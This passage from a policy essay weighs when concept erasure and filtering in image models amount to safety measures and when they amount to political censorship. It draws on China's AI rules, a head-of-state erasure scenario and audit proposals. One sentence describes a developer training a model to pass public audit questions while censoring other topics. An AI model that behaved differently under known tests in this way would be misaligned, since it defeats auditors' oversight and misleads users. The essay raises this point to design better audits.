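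Piao and colleagues conclude that there is no universal definition of safety. This correctly describes the rules companies and governments write, but it doesn't make all those rules equally justified. A filter that follows any policy it is given is an especially clear example of dual use. These filters operate outside the model, but a list of political categories could guide an edit to the model itself just as well.

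### Two meanings of AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official texts use it for both. The government's stated aims in Article 1 of the 2023 Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations.

Western AI companies would probably recognise most of the risks listed in China's national standard. The main exceptions are the few political ones, such as subversion and harm to the nation's image. Western laboratories usually use "safety" to mean that a model shouldn't help someone build a weapon, encourage a suicidal user or escape human control. Under the Chinese rules, safety also means protecting the state's authority and reputation from what a model tells people.

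American image services have also restricted pictures of politicians and protests, so the distinction isn't perfectly clear. However, the companies' stated purpose was to stop people from manipulating elections, and their customers could use another service. A Chinese provider can't choose to allow content that harms the nation's image, and its users can't easily go elsewhere.

Engineers can use the word "safer" to describe both safety edits and censorship. If an engineer reports that a new edit made a model "safer", a reader in either country needs to know what the model stopped producing.

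### Erasing a head of state

Suppose an image model can draw a country's president, and someone erases the president's likeness. Every request for the president now produces an unknown person. The edit to the weights could be identical in each of these four situations:

| Who orders the edit | Is it public? | Can users appeal? | Are satire and news spared? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company, for all presidential candidates before an election | Yes | Yes | Yes | A safety measure, though people may dispute whether it is needed |
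| An independent court, after a complaint about fake nude pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably legitimate if the order is narrow |
| A company that fears trouble from the government | No | No | No | State-directed censorship, even without an explicit order |
| The president's own office | No | No | No | Censorship under both of Ball and Hackemann's conditions |

No single condition determines whether an edit is safety or censorship. If the president's office announced its order, the edit would still be censorship, but people would at least know to look for pictures elsewhere. If the company in the first row protected the president but not the rival candidates, publishing the rule wouldn't make it fair. If the company kept an even-handed edit secret, nobody outside could check that it was even-handed.

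The hardest condition for erasure to meet is sparing satire and news. A cartoonist who wants the president drawn as a baby and a forger who wants a photograph of the president under arrest both type the president's name, and the edit redirects it in both cases. An engineer might try to erase only "a photo of the president" and leave "a cartoon of the president", since the words before a name affect how the model represents it. None of the experiments covered here tested this. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead describes the goal of erasure as "absolute removal".

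A filter that examines each request could, in principle, be more selective. One policy that Piao and colleagues tested allows cartoons that exaggerate a leader's features and photographs of protesters burning a flag, but forbids a picture of a leader in a rifle's crosshairs. That is a sensible place to draw the line. But the best filter in their main comparison scored only 23 out of 100 under this policy, compared with 73 under a stricter, more conventional one. The policy also covers gore and self-harm and forbids relatively few of the pictures, which can lower the score, so the result is weak evidence about satire in particular. It does suggest that a filter won't necessarily apply an exception written into its policy.

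Erasing one leader from a model can also affect others. Grebe and colleagues erased the former German chancellor Angela Merkel from a recent image model and classed this as protecting her rights. She disappeared from all 100 test pictures, but the share of pictures in which Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama were recognisable also fell, from 100% to 75% on average. With an earlier method, it was 17%. A court-ordered edit to remove one politician could therefore also remove others whom the court never considered.

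Supporters of erasure can reply that fake pictures of politicians do damage. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* argues that erasing the faces of celebrities and private individuals helps prevent deepfakes and harassment. This argument is good for a private person, whom the public has little need to depict, but weaker for a head of state, whom people have good reason to criticise and mock.

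The protection is also incomplete, because a forger can use another model, retrain the edited one or upload a real photograph for a system to alter. People with a strong motive are the most likely to do this, while someone who wanted a quick cartoon will probably give up. Clear labels on realistic AI pictures would do less damage to satire, although a forger could try to remove them.

Another reply is that courts will prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann agree that constitutions and independent courts offer some protection in liberal democracies, and cite European laws that forbid certain kinds of manipulation and require companies to report on risks. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model. But it might protect a company that chose on its own to slant its model, because companies also have free speech rights.

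Courts are least useful where state censorship is most likely. Even a good court can't act on an edit that nobody knows about, and a German court's ruling would have little force over a developer in China.

### Lists, audits and a choice of models

The simplest proposed safeguard is transparency about erased concepts, which Grebe and colleagues call for. A public list would work well for copyrighted characters and politicians, since users would know that the omission was deliberate. Researchers could also notice if the list included only one party's leaders.

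A complete public list of erased concepts would harm some of the people erasure is supposed to help. If a woman asks a company to remove her likeness because someone has been making fake nudes of her, publishing her name would draw attention to the abuse. The company could publish the number of private people whose likenesses it has erased and show their names only to an independent auditor, while listing public figures and political subjects in full.

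Developers would also have to be honest. A company acting on a secret government order would leave the names covered by the order off its list or publish no list at all. An auditor with the weights from before and after an edit might catch the omission, but no one can tell from the list alone whether it is complete.

Ball and Hackemann want developers to give independent auditors information about their training data, methods and policies. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure to the authorities, but recognise that disclosure rules fail when a developer is outside the law's jurisdiction or the state is doing the censoring. For those cases they propose standard tests that need no cooperation and cover political contexts worldwide. Most current tests deal with one country, a few topics or the difference between left and right.

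Once the questions in a standard test are public, a developer can train the model to answer those and censor the rest. Ball and Hackemann want the tests to keep changing, which would help, and auditors could also keep some questions secret. But neither measure would detect censorship of information on a local activist whom no auditor thinks to ask about.

Ball and Hackemann's other main proposal is to preserve competition between models. They doubt that any single model can be neutral, and they compare models to newspapers, since readers get a fairer picture from many than from one. Competition also lets ordinary users easily check one model against another. If they ask two unrelated models for a portrait of the same person and one produces a stranger's face, they have a reason to look further.

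This works only if the models are independent. State media and the deletion of web pages can affect many developers' training data, so several models may have the same gap. The people who most need an alternative also often live where the government has blocked it.

Ball and Hackemann also want to teach users to expect censorship and manipulation. They cite studies in which short lessons made people better at recognising misinformation. Noticing that a fact is missing is harder, because the user has nothing false to examine. The most practical lesson may be to check important answers against another source, especially when a model is unexpectedly vague.

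Giving users control over an edit would change its nature more than any notice could, because an edit they can switch off is closer to a preference than to censorship. *ACE* mentions the possibility of keeping several edited versions of a model and switching between them. A company could offer a school a version without nudity and let adults choose the original. A government that wanted to hide something would be unlikely to allow such a choice.
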